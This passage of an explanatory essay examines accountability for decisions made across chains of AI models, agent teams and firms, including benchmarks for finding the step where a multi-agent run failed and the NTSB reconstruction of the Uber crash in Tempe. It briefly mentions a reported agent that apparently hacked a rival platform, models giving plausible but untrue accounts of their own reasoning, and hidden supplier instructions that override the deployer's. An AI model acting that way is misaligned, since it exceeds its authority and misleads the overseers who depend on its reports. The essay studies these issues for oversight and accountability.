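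| **Mean squared error** | How far apart the slopes are | Rose at the median and the 90th percentile, but seemed to improve slightly at the 10th |
| **Recourse error** | How much further a person must move to change the outcome when following the supply-chain explanation | Rose with depth and width |

The exception occurred for the inputs whose two explanations were already closest, and the differences there were tiny. This may be because each network ended in a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, so both explanations may have been close to zero for some inputs.

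The practical use of an explanation is recourse, which means showing rejected applicants what to change. Applicants who followed the supply-chain explanation consistently had a longer route, partly because of its lower cosine similarity to the true slopes. On a nearly flat surface, the shortest route follows those slopes, and a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to them requires travelling 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as far. The distance is also purely geometric, so it treats a year of experience and a change of age as steps that anyone could take.

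Hopkins and colleagues concede that the training conditions are not necessarily realistic, but argue that this does not matter because they measure the accuracy of the explanations, not the predictions. They could even have used untrained networks. This is a good defence of the direction of the result, because multiplying uncertain slopes compounds errors whatever the slopes describe. But it does not help estimate the size of the errors in a commercial hiring product, which depends on how steep and curved the models are and how thoroughly each firm samples.

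The sampling here used only 50 altered copies, while LIME commonly uses about 1,000. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of copies, so using 1,000 would make it about 4.5 times smaller. The end-to-end explanation used as the benchmark was also a LIME estimate, so part of the measured gap comes from its own error.

### The cost of querying the whole chain

An employer could avoid multiplying slopes by sending each altered copy of an application through the entire chain and fitting one set of slopes to the final scores. Hopkins and colleagues mention this option in a footnote but do not pursue it. An explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, which could raise the bill for upstream services by several orders of magnitude.

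Explaining a single disputed decision may still cost little. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that 50 LIME explanations of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100, or about $2 each. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, needed about 440 model calls to explain one loan application with 21 features using SHAP, a different method. An employer could easily afford this when an applicant complains, but at $2 each, explaining all 1.1 billion rejections that Workday reported would cost $2.2 billion.

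Liu and colleagues also cut the cost by generating explanations from a cheaper model, after checking that it behaves like the expensive one. This preserved over 90 per cent of the explanations' fidelity at 11 per cent of the cost. But they tested it on judging the sentiment of sentences, answering exam questions and giving short factual answers, and a chain of hiring products may have no cheap equivalent.

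Passing explanations along also costs money, because each firm has to query its own model. To keep the combined error over five stages to 10 per cent, each firm would have to reduce its own error to about 4.5 per cent, which takes roughly five times as many samples as a 10 per cent error. If sampling is equally efficient in both cases, the five firms together would run their models about five times as often as for one end-to-end explanation of the same accuracy. The objection to direct querying is therefore mainly about who pays for the computation and at what price, rather than how much computation it takes.

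If one of the models is a language model, a firm might try to save money by asking it to explain its own output. AlMarri and colleagues asked four small open models whether each factor in a financial prediction would push the result up, down or neither way. The best model's answers matched the measured effect for 57 per cent of factors on average, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Larger and newer models may do better. But a single wrong sign reverses the combined explanation, since 2 × 3 = 6 but 2 × (−3) = −6, and an applicant would then get advice to do the opposite of what would help.

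Price is one obstacle, but a supplier may also refuse to answer test queries or explain its results. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that reliance on proprietary services can prevent tracing beyond a single company, and that few or no standards exist for explanations passed between companies.

### Exact slopes and shared credit

A company that owns a neural network can calculate its slopes exactly from the network's equations instead of estimating them by sampling. If every firm did this, σ would be zero, the firm furthest upstream would have no error to pass on, and the limit in Theorem 1 would fall to zero. All the models in the simulation were neural networks. The theorem therefore applies to firms that exchange estimates, and does not show that dividing a system among firms makes accurate explanation impossible. A firm that only resells another company's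 model would still have to sample.

Owners have a reason to withhold exact slopes. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) points out that the slopes of a linear model are its parameters, so one exact explanation reveals the whole model. Less precise explanations may be safer to share. In *Cutpurse*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that rankings of influential features gave no systematic help in copying the models they tested. But rankings are harder for firms to combine than slopes, because they cannot be multiplied.

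*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022), published three years before the theorem, proposed passing on shares of credit instead of slopes. Suppose a bank's model scores an applicant 20 points below a comparison customer, and the bank attributes 12 of those points to a fraud score it bought. The bank sends that figure to the fraud-scoring company, which divides it among its own inputs, perhaps nine points for a short credit history and three for a recent change of address. The company returns these figures without revealing its model. The method repeats this for many comparison customers and averages the results. The shares at each stage must add up to the amount received, so a mistake can assign points to the wrong input but cannot inflate the total.

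Chen and colleagues tested the method on credit data with a simulated fraud model, credit model and bank model. For each explanation method, they removed the five of 22 features it ranked most important and measured how much the predictions changed. Their method was competitive with the best methods that had access to all three models, and ran several orders of magnitude faster.

This is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading of the theorem, but it comes from a two-stage chain that one research team controlled. Real companies would have to cooperate, and each would need data on the same customers to use for comparison. Chen and colleagues also warn that the method is an approximation. They suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions, but acknowledge that neither is feasible when the models belong to different companies.

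### What an explanation of the whole leaves out

An applicant given an accurate end-to-end explanation would learn that another year of experience adds 6 points. They would not learn whether this came from slopes of 2 and 3 or of 1 and 6, so they could not tell which company's model made experience count for so much. Similarly, Neumann and Singh point out that auditing an application as a whole avoids the problem of the chain, but the auditor no longer learns how the outcome came about. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, because different combinations can produce a final product that behaves the same way.

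To explain a decision that passes through several companies, a firm needs to know how the companies' outputs combine, as well as how much each output changes with its input. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) gives the example of a medical model in which one part calculates a risk from age and another calculates a risk from blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts still needs to know whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) sets out a formal condition under which explanations of the parts combine into a faithful explanation of the whole. Meeting this condition requires knowing how the parts connect, but the firm at the end of the chain does not know about hidden interactions between them.

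An explanation of the right component can be more useful for finding a fault than one of the whole system. *HEXAR* (2026) compared ways of explaining a robot's behaviour. Selecting the relevant component and using only its explanation worked better than giving one language model information about everything. Combining all the components' explanations fell in between, because the irrelevant ones obscured the cause. The robot's designers could see every component, but an employer may not know which supplier to ask.

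Some influences do not appear in any explanation based on inputs. In a second experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to distinguish land birds from water birds. They first trained base models, as a supplier would, under various fairness rules that limited how differently a model could treat pictures with land and water backgrounds. They then adapted these models under rules of their own, as a customer would. The stricter the supplier's rule, the more accuracy the customer had to give up for a given level of fairness, and the supplier's rule mattered more than the customer's. The customer could undo the supplier's rule only by compromising its other aims. A customer with full access to the adapted model could explain any classification from input to output without learning that a supplier's decision had limited what the customer could achieve.

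An end-to-end explanation describes the chain of models as it is when someone queries it. If a supplier has replaced its model since the decision, the explanation reflects the new model, and the rejected applicant learns what would matter if she applied now. An employer that wanted to explain past decisions would have to compute each explanation when it made the decision, or get every supplier to keep its old model running.

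## Teams of AI agents, where the full transcript does not settle the cause

The companies in the last section passed one another numbers that showed little about how anyone had arrived at them. Teams of AI agents pass messages in plain language instead, and the company that runs them can store every message. But even a complete record may still not be enough to reconstruct a decision.

A language model agent is a program that gives a language model a goal, carries out the actions in the model's reply and feeds back the results, repeating until the task is finished. The actions are mostly calls to tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. In a team, each agent has its own role and instructions, and one agent's output becomes part of the next one's input.

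Suppose a charity gives hardship grants to people with a monthly income of up to €1,500 and uses three agents to process applications. The intake agent reads the applicant's bank statement and reports the income. The policy agent looks up the current limit. The decision agent compares the two figures and writes to the applicant. A complete transcript would contain every instruction, message and tool result, in order.

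### Naming the agent and the step

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. For each run, experts marked which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error. People designed some of the systems by hand, and software assembled the others. Logs from the hand-designed systems averaged 29 steps, compared with 9 for the software-assembled ones.

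The definition of a decisive error relies on an imagined correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step t had acted correctly. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the marked step from the log. They gave a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time until it identified an error, or repeatedly asked it which half of the log contained the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Identifying the agent is easier because there are fewer agents than steps, and a model can pick the right agent but the wrong message from that agent.

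In the same year, Cemri and colleagues studied what kinds of failure occur. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types in three groups and comes with about 1,600 logs. Three annotators who independently classified 15 of the logs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is high, though the sample is small. The annotators were agreeing on what had gone wrong in a run, for example that an agent had repeated steps or lost the conversation history, and did not have to agree on which step had caused the failure.

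### Where attribution stood in late 2026

Newer models find the decisive step much more often. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the shorter logs, with 52.4 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the longer ones, with 39.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent, with 66.7 per cent on the shorter logs and 82.1 per cent on the longer ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 shorter and 28 longer logs. If so, one more correct answer on the longer logs would have added 3.6 points. The ranking of the models therefore means little, but the improvement since 2025 is too large to be due to chance.

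The Who&When logs, however, contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of the cases. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures with full logs of inputs, outputs, tool results and system design. They also kept each system working so that an investigator could rerun it.

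| What the investigating software could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full logs and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full logs nearly doubled the software's accuracy at identifying the marked step, so records matter. But even with full logs and a working copy of the system, the software missed that step two times out of three. The models that Chen and colleagues compared date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

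One result from November 2026 looks far better than any of these. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to pick out the faulty step from the words and word fragments in each log entry. The program takes about nine milliseconds per log and needs no language model. It found the exact step in about 91 per cent of the text logs in *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to Who&When. It was much less accurate on natural failures, meaning errors that agents made without a researcher's intervention. The table uses the larger benchmark's reported average, which is slightly below 91 per cent.

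| Collection | Origin of the errors | Average length of log | Random guess | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, text logs | Researchers inserted them | 6 entries | 31.1% | 88.5% |
| CatchBench | Natural | 9 steps | 11.9% | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27 steps | 8.7% | 27.1% |

Log length explains part of the difference, but the CatchBench logs are short too, and the program still missed most of the errors in them. The program also had at most a couple of hundred natural failures to learn from, compared with about 5,000 inserted ones.

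A third explanation is that inserting an error leaves traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the two systems in Who&When Pro whose agents write out their reasoning, which together account for more than half of the text logs. A simple classifier that processed the reasoning at each step separately found the faulty step in 95 per cent of runs from one system and in all 311 runs from the other. In 310 of those 311 runs, the written reasoning stopped after the inserted error.

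This matters because recognizing an error normally requires comparing steps. For example, an agent that says it is ready to put a book away has made a mistake only if an earlier step shows that it never found the book. A program that recognizes errors without comparing steps must be relying on something else. Duan and colleagues' program uses the same kind of word statistics as this classifier, and it still scored 86.8 per cent when they hid the content words. Much of its success probably comes from such traces, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

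Xu and Gao found the same pattern in another collection. Their word-based classifier located 65.7 per cent of inserted errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that read the whole log up to each point, located 48.1 per cent of inserted errors and 54.5 per cent of natural ones. For real failures, the best methods of late 2026 find the marked step roughly a third to a half of the time. The figures of 90 per cent and above come from tests on inserted errors.

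### Two errors and no decisive step

Suppose someone with a monthly income of €1,400 applies to the charity. The intake agent mistakes a €300 tax refund for earnings and reports €1,700. The policy agent opens an old web page and reports last year's limit, €1,300. The decision agent correctly finds that €1,700 is more than €1,300 and refuses the grant.

| | Income reported | Limit reported | Result |
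|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | €1,700 | €1,300 | Refused |
| Intake agent corrected | €1,400 | €1,300 | Refused |
| Policy agent corrected | €1,700 | €1,500 | Refused |
| Both corrected | €1,400 | €1,500 | Approved |

The charity has the full transcript, which is short, and both errors are obvious in it. But correcting either one alone leaves the refusal in place, so no step meets the definition of a decisive error. The set in the formula is empty and has no earliest member. This is the undecided kind of failure from the loan example, in which a broker and a manager had each done enough for the application to fail.

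An annotator required to label one cause would probably choose the intake agent, because its error came first. Choosing the earliest error is a poor rule if the two agents work at the same time and one happens to finish a fraction of a second earlier.

TraceElephant defines the cause differently, as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, given who was supposed to check the work. If the decision agent's job is only to compare two numbers, failure became inevitable when the intake agent reported €1,700, and the policy agent is not blamed, even though its mistake would have caused the failure by itself. If the decision agent's instructions tell it to check the figures it receives, the same events put the blame on the decision agent.

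A third approach divides the blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a software tool for investigating failed runs, uses Shapley values from game theory when errors interact. These average each participant's contribution over every possible order. If the charity corrects the intake agent first, that correction achieves nothing and the second achieves everything. In the opposite order, the contributions are swapped. Each error's average contribution is therefore (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = ½. The shares are equal because the method gives both orders the same weight. That result seems fair here, but nothing in the transcript requires equal weighting.

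The way researchers build their tests makes the problem easy to overlook. According to *ReCast* (2026), each case in Who&When Pro was made by inserting an error into a successful run, and was kept only if the run then failed. Every run is therefore known to succeed without the inserted error, so the collection cannot normally include a run with two independent errors, each sufficient by itself to cause the failure. A method could score 100 per cent on these cases and still be no use in explaining the charity's refusal. *CausalFlow* (2026), which replaces one step of a failed run and re-executes the rest, would likewise find no single replacement that reverses the refusal.

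Other researchers have stopped looking for a single step that caused the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks all the steps that contributed to it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that failures often have several reasonable explanations, depending on how the reader thinks the agents should have approached the task. If a team of agents writes code to answer a question and gets it wrong, one expert may accept that approach and look for a bug, while another may think the agents should have searched the web first.

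Three experts read the same 289 logs and marked every step that had helped cause the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the marked steps, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one expert. Some of this disagreement may come from how the experts marked the logs. They could mark as many steps as they liked and had no shared standard for what to count. A strict reader would mark many steps that nobody else had, and a tired one would miss some. With a shared definition, Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed more often. On a scale similar to Cohen's kappa, they reached 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step before they discussed the uncertain cases.

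Long logs create a practical difficulty because the reader may overlook a step or forget an earlier one. The experts in the study by In and colleagues needed about half an hour for each of the longer logs. Better tools should reduce this difficulty. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small language models while the models processed a log. For one model with seven billion parameters, the classifier found the faulty step in 47.6 per cent of the shorter logs, whereas the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. The model's activations therefore contained information about the faulty step that the usual way of asking did not bring out.

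The charity's case has only a few steps, but even a perfect reader would find none of them decisive. More capable models cannot change this, because the difficulty comes from the definition of a decisive step. The same difficulty limits what the accuracy figures can mean, because a tool that disagrees with a label is not necessarily wrong if experts disagree about that label.

How much this matters depends on why someone is asking. To improve its system, the charity should correct both agents, and it does not need to know which one caused the refusal. But if it bought the agents from different suppliers, and each contract requires the supplier to pay for refusals its agent caused, the charity does need to know, and it cannot find out from the transcript. Each supplier can use the table to show that the applicant would have been refused anyway.

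### Instructions from several companies

A deployer such as the charity often cannot see every instruction its agents receive, although the example so far has assumed that it can. A language model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that come before the user's request and take priority over it. The model's provider writes the first layer of this prompt, an intermediary that turns the model into a product may add another, and the deployer adds its own. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that most of these parties see only their own contribution, and that nobody may be able to see the whole prompt.

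Suppose the charity instructs its intake agent to ignore one-off payments, but the company that sold the agent has added an instruction, which the charity has never seen, to count all incoming payments as income. If the agent follows the seller's instruction, the charity's records will show an instruction to ignore the tax refund, followed by an income figure that includes it. Whoever wrote the seller's instruction is responsible, but the charity will conclude that the model made a mistake.

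Asking the agent would not reliably reveal the hidden line. A system prompt that Microsoft suggests to its Azure OpenAI customers tells the model to decline requests for its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". A model's account of its own reasoning may also be plausible but untrue, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes.

Even a list of all the instructions would not be enough if it left out which layer each one came from. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models 50 descriptions of a person's religion, health, politics or other characteristics, putting the same description sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. In one experiment the models described social groups, and in the other they ranked people for resource allocation in 40 scenarios.

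In all six models, placing the same information in the system prompt produced more biased descriptions than placing it elsewhere, and the difference was greater for larger models. It could also shift the models' rankings further from those they produced without the information. The experiment is simpler than a real chain, since it moved one piece of information and did not test conflicting instructions from three companies. It also could not include the top layer, the providers' own system prompts, because providers keep these secret from researchers and deployers.

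When agents belong to different companies, there may be no single transcript, because each company holds its own agent's instructions, memory and private messages. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares such teams with the ones in MAST, which share a workspace, and finds some failures that can occur only across a company boundary. The same act may also serve one party well and fail another. If a hotel's agent sells a non-refundable room to a traveller's agent that asked for a flexible one, the hotel may see nothing to investigate.

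Reed and colleagues mention a possible real case of an agent acting across company boundaries. In July 2026 The Times ran the headline "OpenAI: Rogue AI agent hacked rival platform by itself". The words "by itself" imply that the agent was the cause. To confirm that, an investigator would need to know who set the agent's goal, what access it had, and which instructions applied at each layer. They would also need the platform's records, which belong to the rival.

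### Can a company simply run the agents again?

Agent teams are arguably easier to investigate than human organizations. The remaining gaps in the Robodebt inquiry mostly concerned things officials had said but not written down. Agents whose messages all pass through one piece of software have no private conversations, and they do not forget, retire or have careers to protect. Most importantly, a company can change one message between its agents and run the rest again, whereas nobody can put the missing legal advice back into the 2015 cabinet proposal and find out how the ministers would have voted.

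Rerunning the agents is also more trustworthy than guessing from the log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues in its title that anyone who claims an earlier event caused a failure should run the version without that event. Readers of a log tend to assume that a correction would have worked, but the agents might still have failed later for another reason.

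The first complication is randomness. A language model normally chooses each word by a weighted random draw, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Even when the model is set to always choose the most likely word, its output can vary, because servers process many customers' requests together, which can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The hardware rounds each sum, so a different order can produce a slightly different total and, occasionally, a different word. During a long task, one different word can lead the agents to a different website.

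A single successful rerun therefore proves very little. Suppose a company reruns a failed task 100 times from a suspect step onwards without changing anything, and 60 of the reruns succeed. It then corrects the step, and 90 of another 100 reruns succeed. The correction raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. With only 10 reruns of each kind, the margin would be about 36 points, and the same improvement could easily be due to chance.

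*Causal Agent Replay* works roughly by resampling a step many times and measuring how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. It also includes a rule for separating the step's own effect from that of the later steps, which the computer must rerun too. The paper tests the method on artificial cases where the cause is known.

Comparisons of this kind give only a probability that the correction would have prevented the original failure. Without the correction, 40 runs in 100 fail, and with it 10 do. If the correction never makes a run fail that would have succeeded, it prevents 30 of every 40 failures, so there is a 75 per cent chance that it would have prevented the original one. More reruns would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 100 per cent. That is enough for a company deciding what to repair first, but it may be less satisfying to an applicant who wants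 to know why she was refused.

Changes to the model are a more serious obstacle. Resampling a step only makes sense with the same model, and most companies rent their models from a provider that regularly replaces them. If the replacement reads the bank statement correctly every time, the charity learns that the problem has gone away, but not how often the old model would have made the mistake. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid this by keeping a copy. It would also need to keep the instructions and surrounding software, which it can do only for the layers it controls.

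Outside sources can also change before the rerun. The charity may have updated or deleted the web page where the policy agent found its limit. If the company saved the page as the agent received it, it can supply that copy during the rerun. But it will have no saved response to a request that the original agents did not make, such as a search for "current income limit" instead of "income limit". The saved records therefore cover less of a corrected run as it departs further from the original.

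Some steps are unsafe to repeat because agents send emails, make payments and change other companies' databases. An investigator cannot pay a supplier 200 times to measure how often the payment goes wrong. Investigators usually run the agents against simulated versions of these systems instead. They then have to show, for example, that a simulated bank would have accepted and refused the same requests as the real one did that day, which again depends on what the bank recorded.

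## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, a pathway that investigators did reconstruct

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors, computers and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. As in the earlier cases, several organizations had a part in the outcome, but here investigators reconstructed most of the pathway, from company decisions months earlier to the last hundredths of a second before impact.

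The investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents without assigning blame. Their final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out 20 months after the crash.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 107 metres ahead. She was crossing from left to right, away from any crosswalk.

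Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's label, it did not use any of the object's earlier positions to predict its new path.

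| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
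| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; it is too late to steer around her, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

A single position does not show which way someone is walking. Herzberg's successive positions would have made her direction obvious, but the software kept discarding them. At a normal pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved nearly 6 metres across the road between the first detection and the moment the software placed her partly in the car's lane.

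The software needed a label that was correct as well as stable. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a few tenths of a second, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. If it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, even though Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from crosswalks.

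The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared or more abruptly than a set limit. The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began.

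If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, when the emergency began, and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the maximum deceleration Uber allowed, it needed

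19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

to stop. The police calculated that the brakes could achieve about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have shortened the distance to 21 metres if they had reached full force instantly. Real brakes do not, so the car probably could not have stopped in time, but hard braking from that moment would have reduced the force of the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

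The NTSB did not explain why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, beyond noting that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. Investigators could reconstruct what happened despite this technical opacity because they knew which labels the software had used, when it had changed them and how it responded to each one.

### What the operator was doing

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to the television station KTNV. The car's camera made the road look much darker than it was, so its video seems to support this account, with Herzberg becoming visible only about two seconds before impact. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see, from 194 metres away, a colleague who stood at the edge of the road in dark clothes with a bicycle.

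Vasquez also told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse, and that just before the crash she was using the tablet on which operators reported unusual events. The tablet's log contained no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. A camera facing the driver's seat had recorded her placing a phone low in the centre console before the journey. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards that spot.

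The safety driver's phone was out of the camera's view, so the video did not show what she was looking at. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had played a television programme throughout the journey. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

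### The decisions behind those seconds

Volvo had equipped the car with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, and Volvo had made that possible. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting commands. Nine months later, the systems were running together.

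At first, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet had made note-taking easier. This let Uber put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car.

People monitor an automated system less carefully the more reliable it seems, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber's cameras could have revealed lapses of attention, but managers rarely looked at the video unless someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had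 ever reviewed Vasquez's video.

The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager.

Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. An order the state's governor signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it did not have to submit one. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB published its report, other companies could still test in Arizona the way Uber had.

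The investigation also estimated what would have happened if some of these conditions had been different.

| Change | Evidence | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking left on | Volvo's simulation of 20 variations in how Herzberg walked | No collision in 17; impact below 10 mph in the other three |
| Uber's software from September 2018 | Uber's simulation | Braking more than four seconds before the original impact; no collision |
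| An attentive operator | The NTSB's analysis of sight lines and braking | Collision probably avoided or less severe |
| A second operator in the car | None | Unknown |

The two companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system was also designed to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. But an independent British laboratory, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided hitting it or slowed considerably.

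In the Tempe crash, any one of several corrections would probably have saved Herzberg, whereas no single correction would have changed the outcome of the refused loan. The ordinary test for a cause therefore identifies several causes of the crash and gives no reason to choose one as the main cause. The earliest decisive error, which researchers look for when AI agents fail, was probably an engineering decision at Uber. The NTSB instead named the last error, Vasquez's failure to watch the road, as the probable cause.

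### Why the reconstruction succeeded

Uber's software recorded every label, prediction and planned action, along with the time of each. Uber kept these logs mainly because its engineers needed them to improve the system; keeping such records can be hard to justify when an organization has no use for them. Uber also played back the sensor data for the investigators. Volvo's recorders had separately stored several seconds of the car's movements, so the investigators could compare those records with Uber's, but the labels existed only in Uber's data.

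The investigators also knew which software the car had been running. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the technical documents behind the final report, identifies it as version 2018.071.3p1. The investigators could therefore relate the logged behaviour to the rules in force that evening, rather than to the revised rules Uber adopted afterwards. Uber could also run the same recorded scene through later software and attribute the difference in behaviour to the changes.

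Federal law allows the NTSB to subpoena evidence. Like the royal commission on Robodebt, it could combine records that no single organization held. However, Uber provided its dataset, and the police had already obtained the streaming records.

The agency also invites organizations with relevant knowledge to take part in an investigation as "parties", which in this case were Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department. The group that examined the automation consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's division and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. This gives companies early access to an inquiry into their own conduct, but they are often the only ones who know what a log entry means.

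Companies have less to fear from cooperating with the NTSB because it does not decide who is liable. Its regulations describe investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. In the Workday case, by contrast, each side had a reason to resist the other's requests, and Workday's lawyers successfully claimed privilege over its bias tests.

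Some evidence was still missing. Uber's policy required a drug test after a crash, but no manager asked Vasquez to take one, and a police examiner found no grounds for testing her. Uber could not document how often managers had checked operators' video. The NTSB timed the software's actions to a tenth of a second, but it attributed the decisions about braking and staffing, including the decision to use only one operator, to Uber as a whole and did not identify the managers who made them.

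### Several causes and one conviction

The NTSB listed several contributing factors besides the probable cause. Uber had not adequately assessed risks, supervised its operators or guarded against automation complacency. Arizona had provided too little oversight, and Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement.

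Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, approves of the NTSB's attention to the loss of vigilance on a route that Vasquez had driven so often, but calls it inexplicable that the agency then named her as the probable cause and Uber as merely contributing. The NTSB's own reasoning gives this objection some support, since the agency concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and that Uber had relied on a person to do so.

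Prosecutors did not charge Uber or its officials, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog SF (2019). Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, accusing her in 2020 of negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

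The law was also clearer about drivers than about companies that test cars. An Arizona statute prohibits watching video while driving. No federal standard required the Volvo's emergency braking, so Uber broke none by switching it off, and the state had no testing permit whose terms Uber could have violated. This difference probably made the operator's negligence easier to establish, though it does not prove that a prosecution of the company would have failed.

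In 2020 Uber announced that it was selling its self-driving division to Aurora, another self-driving company, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The NTSB had recommended that the division finish building a formal safety management system. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed this recommendation in April 2024, after Uber had sold the division.

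### The moral crumple zone

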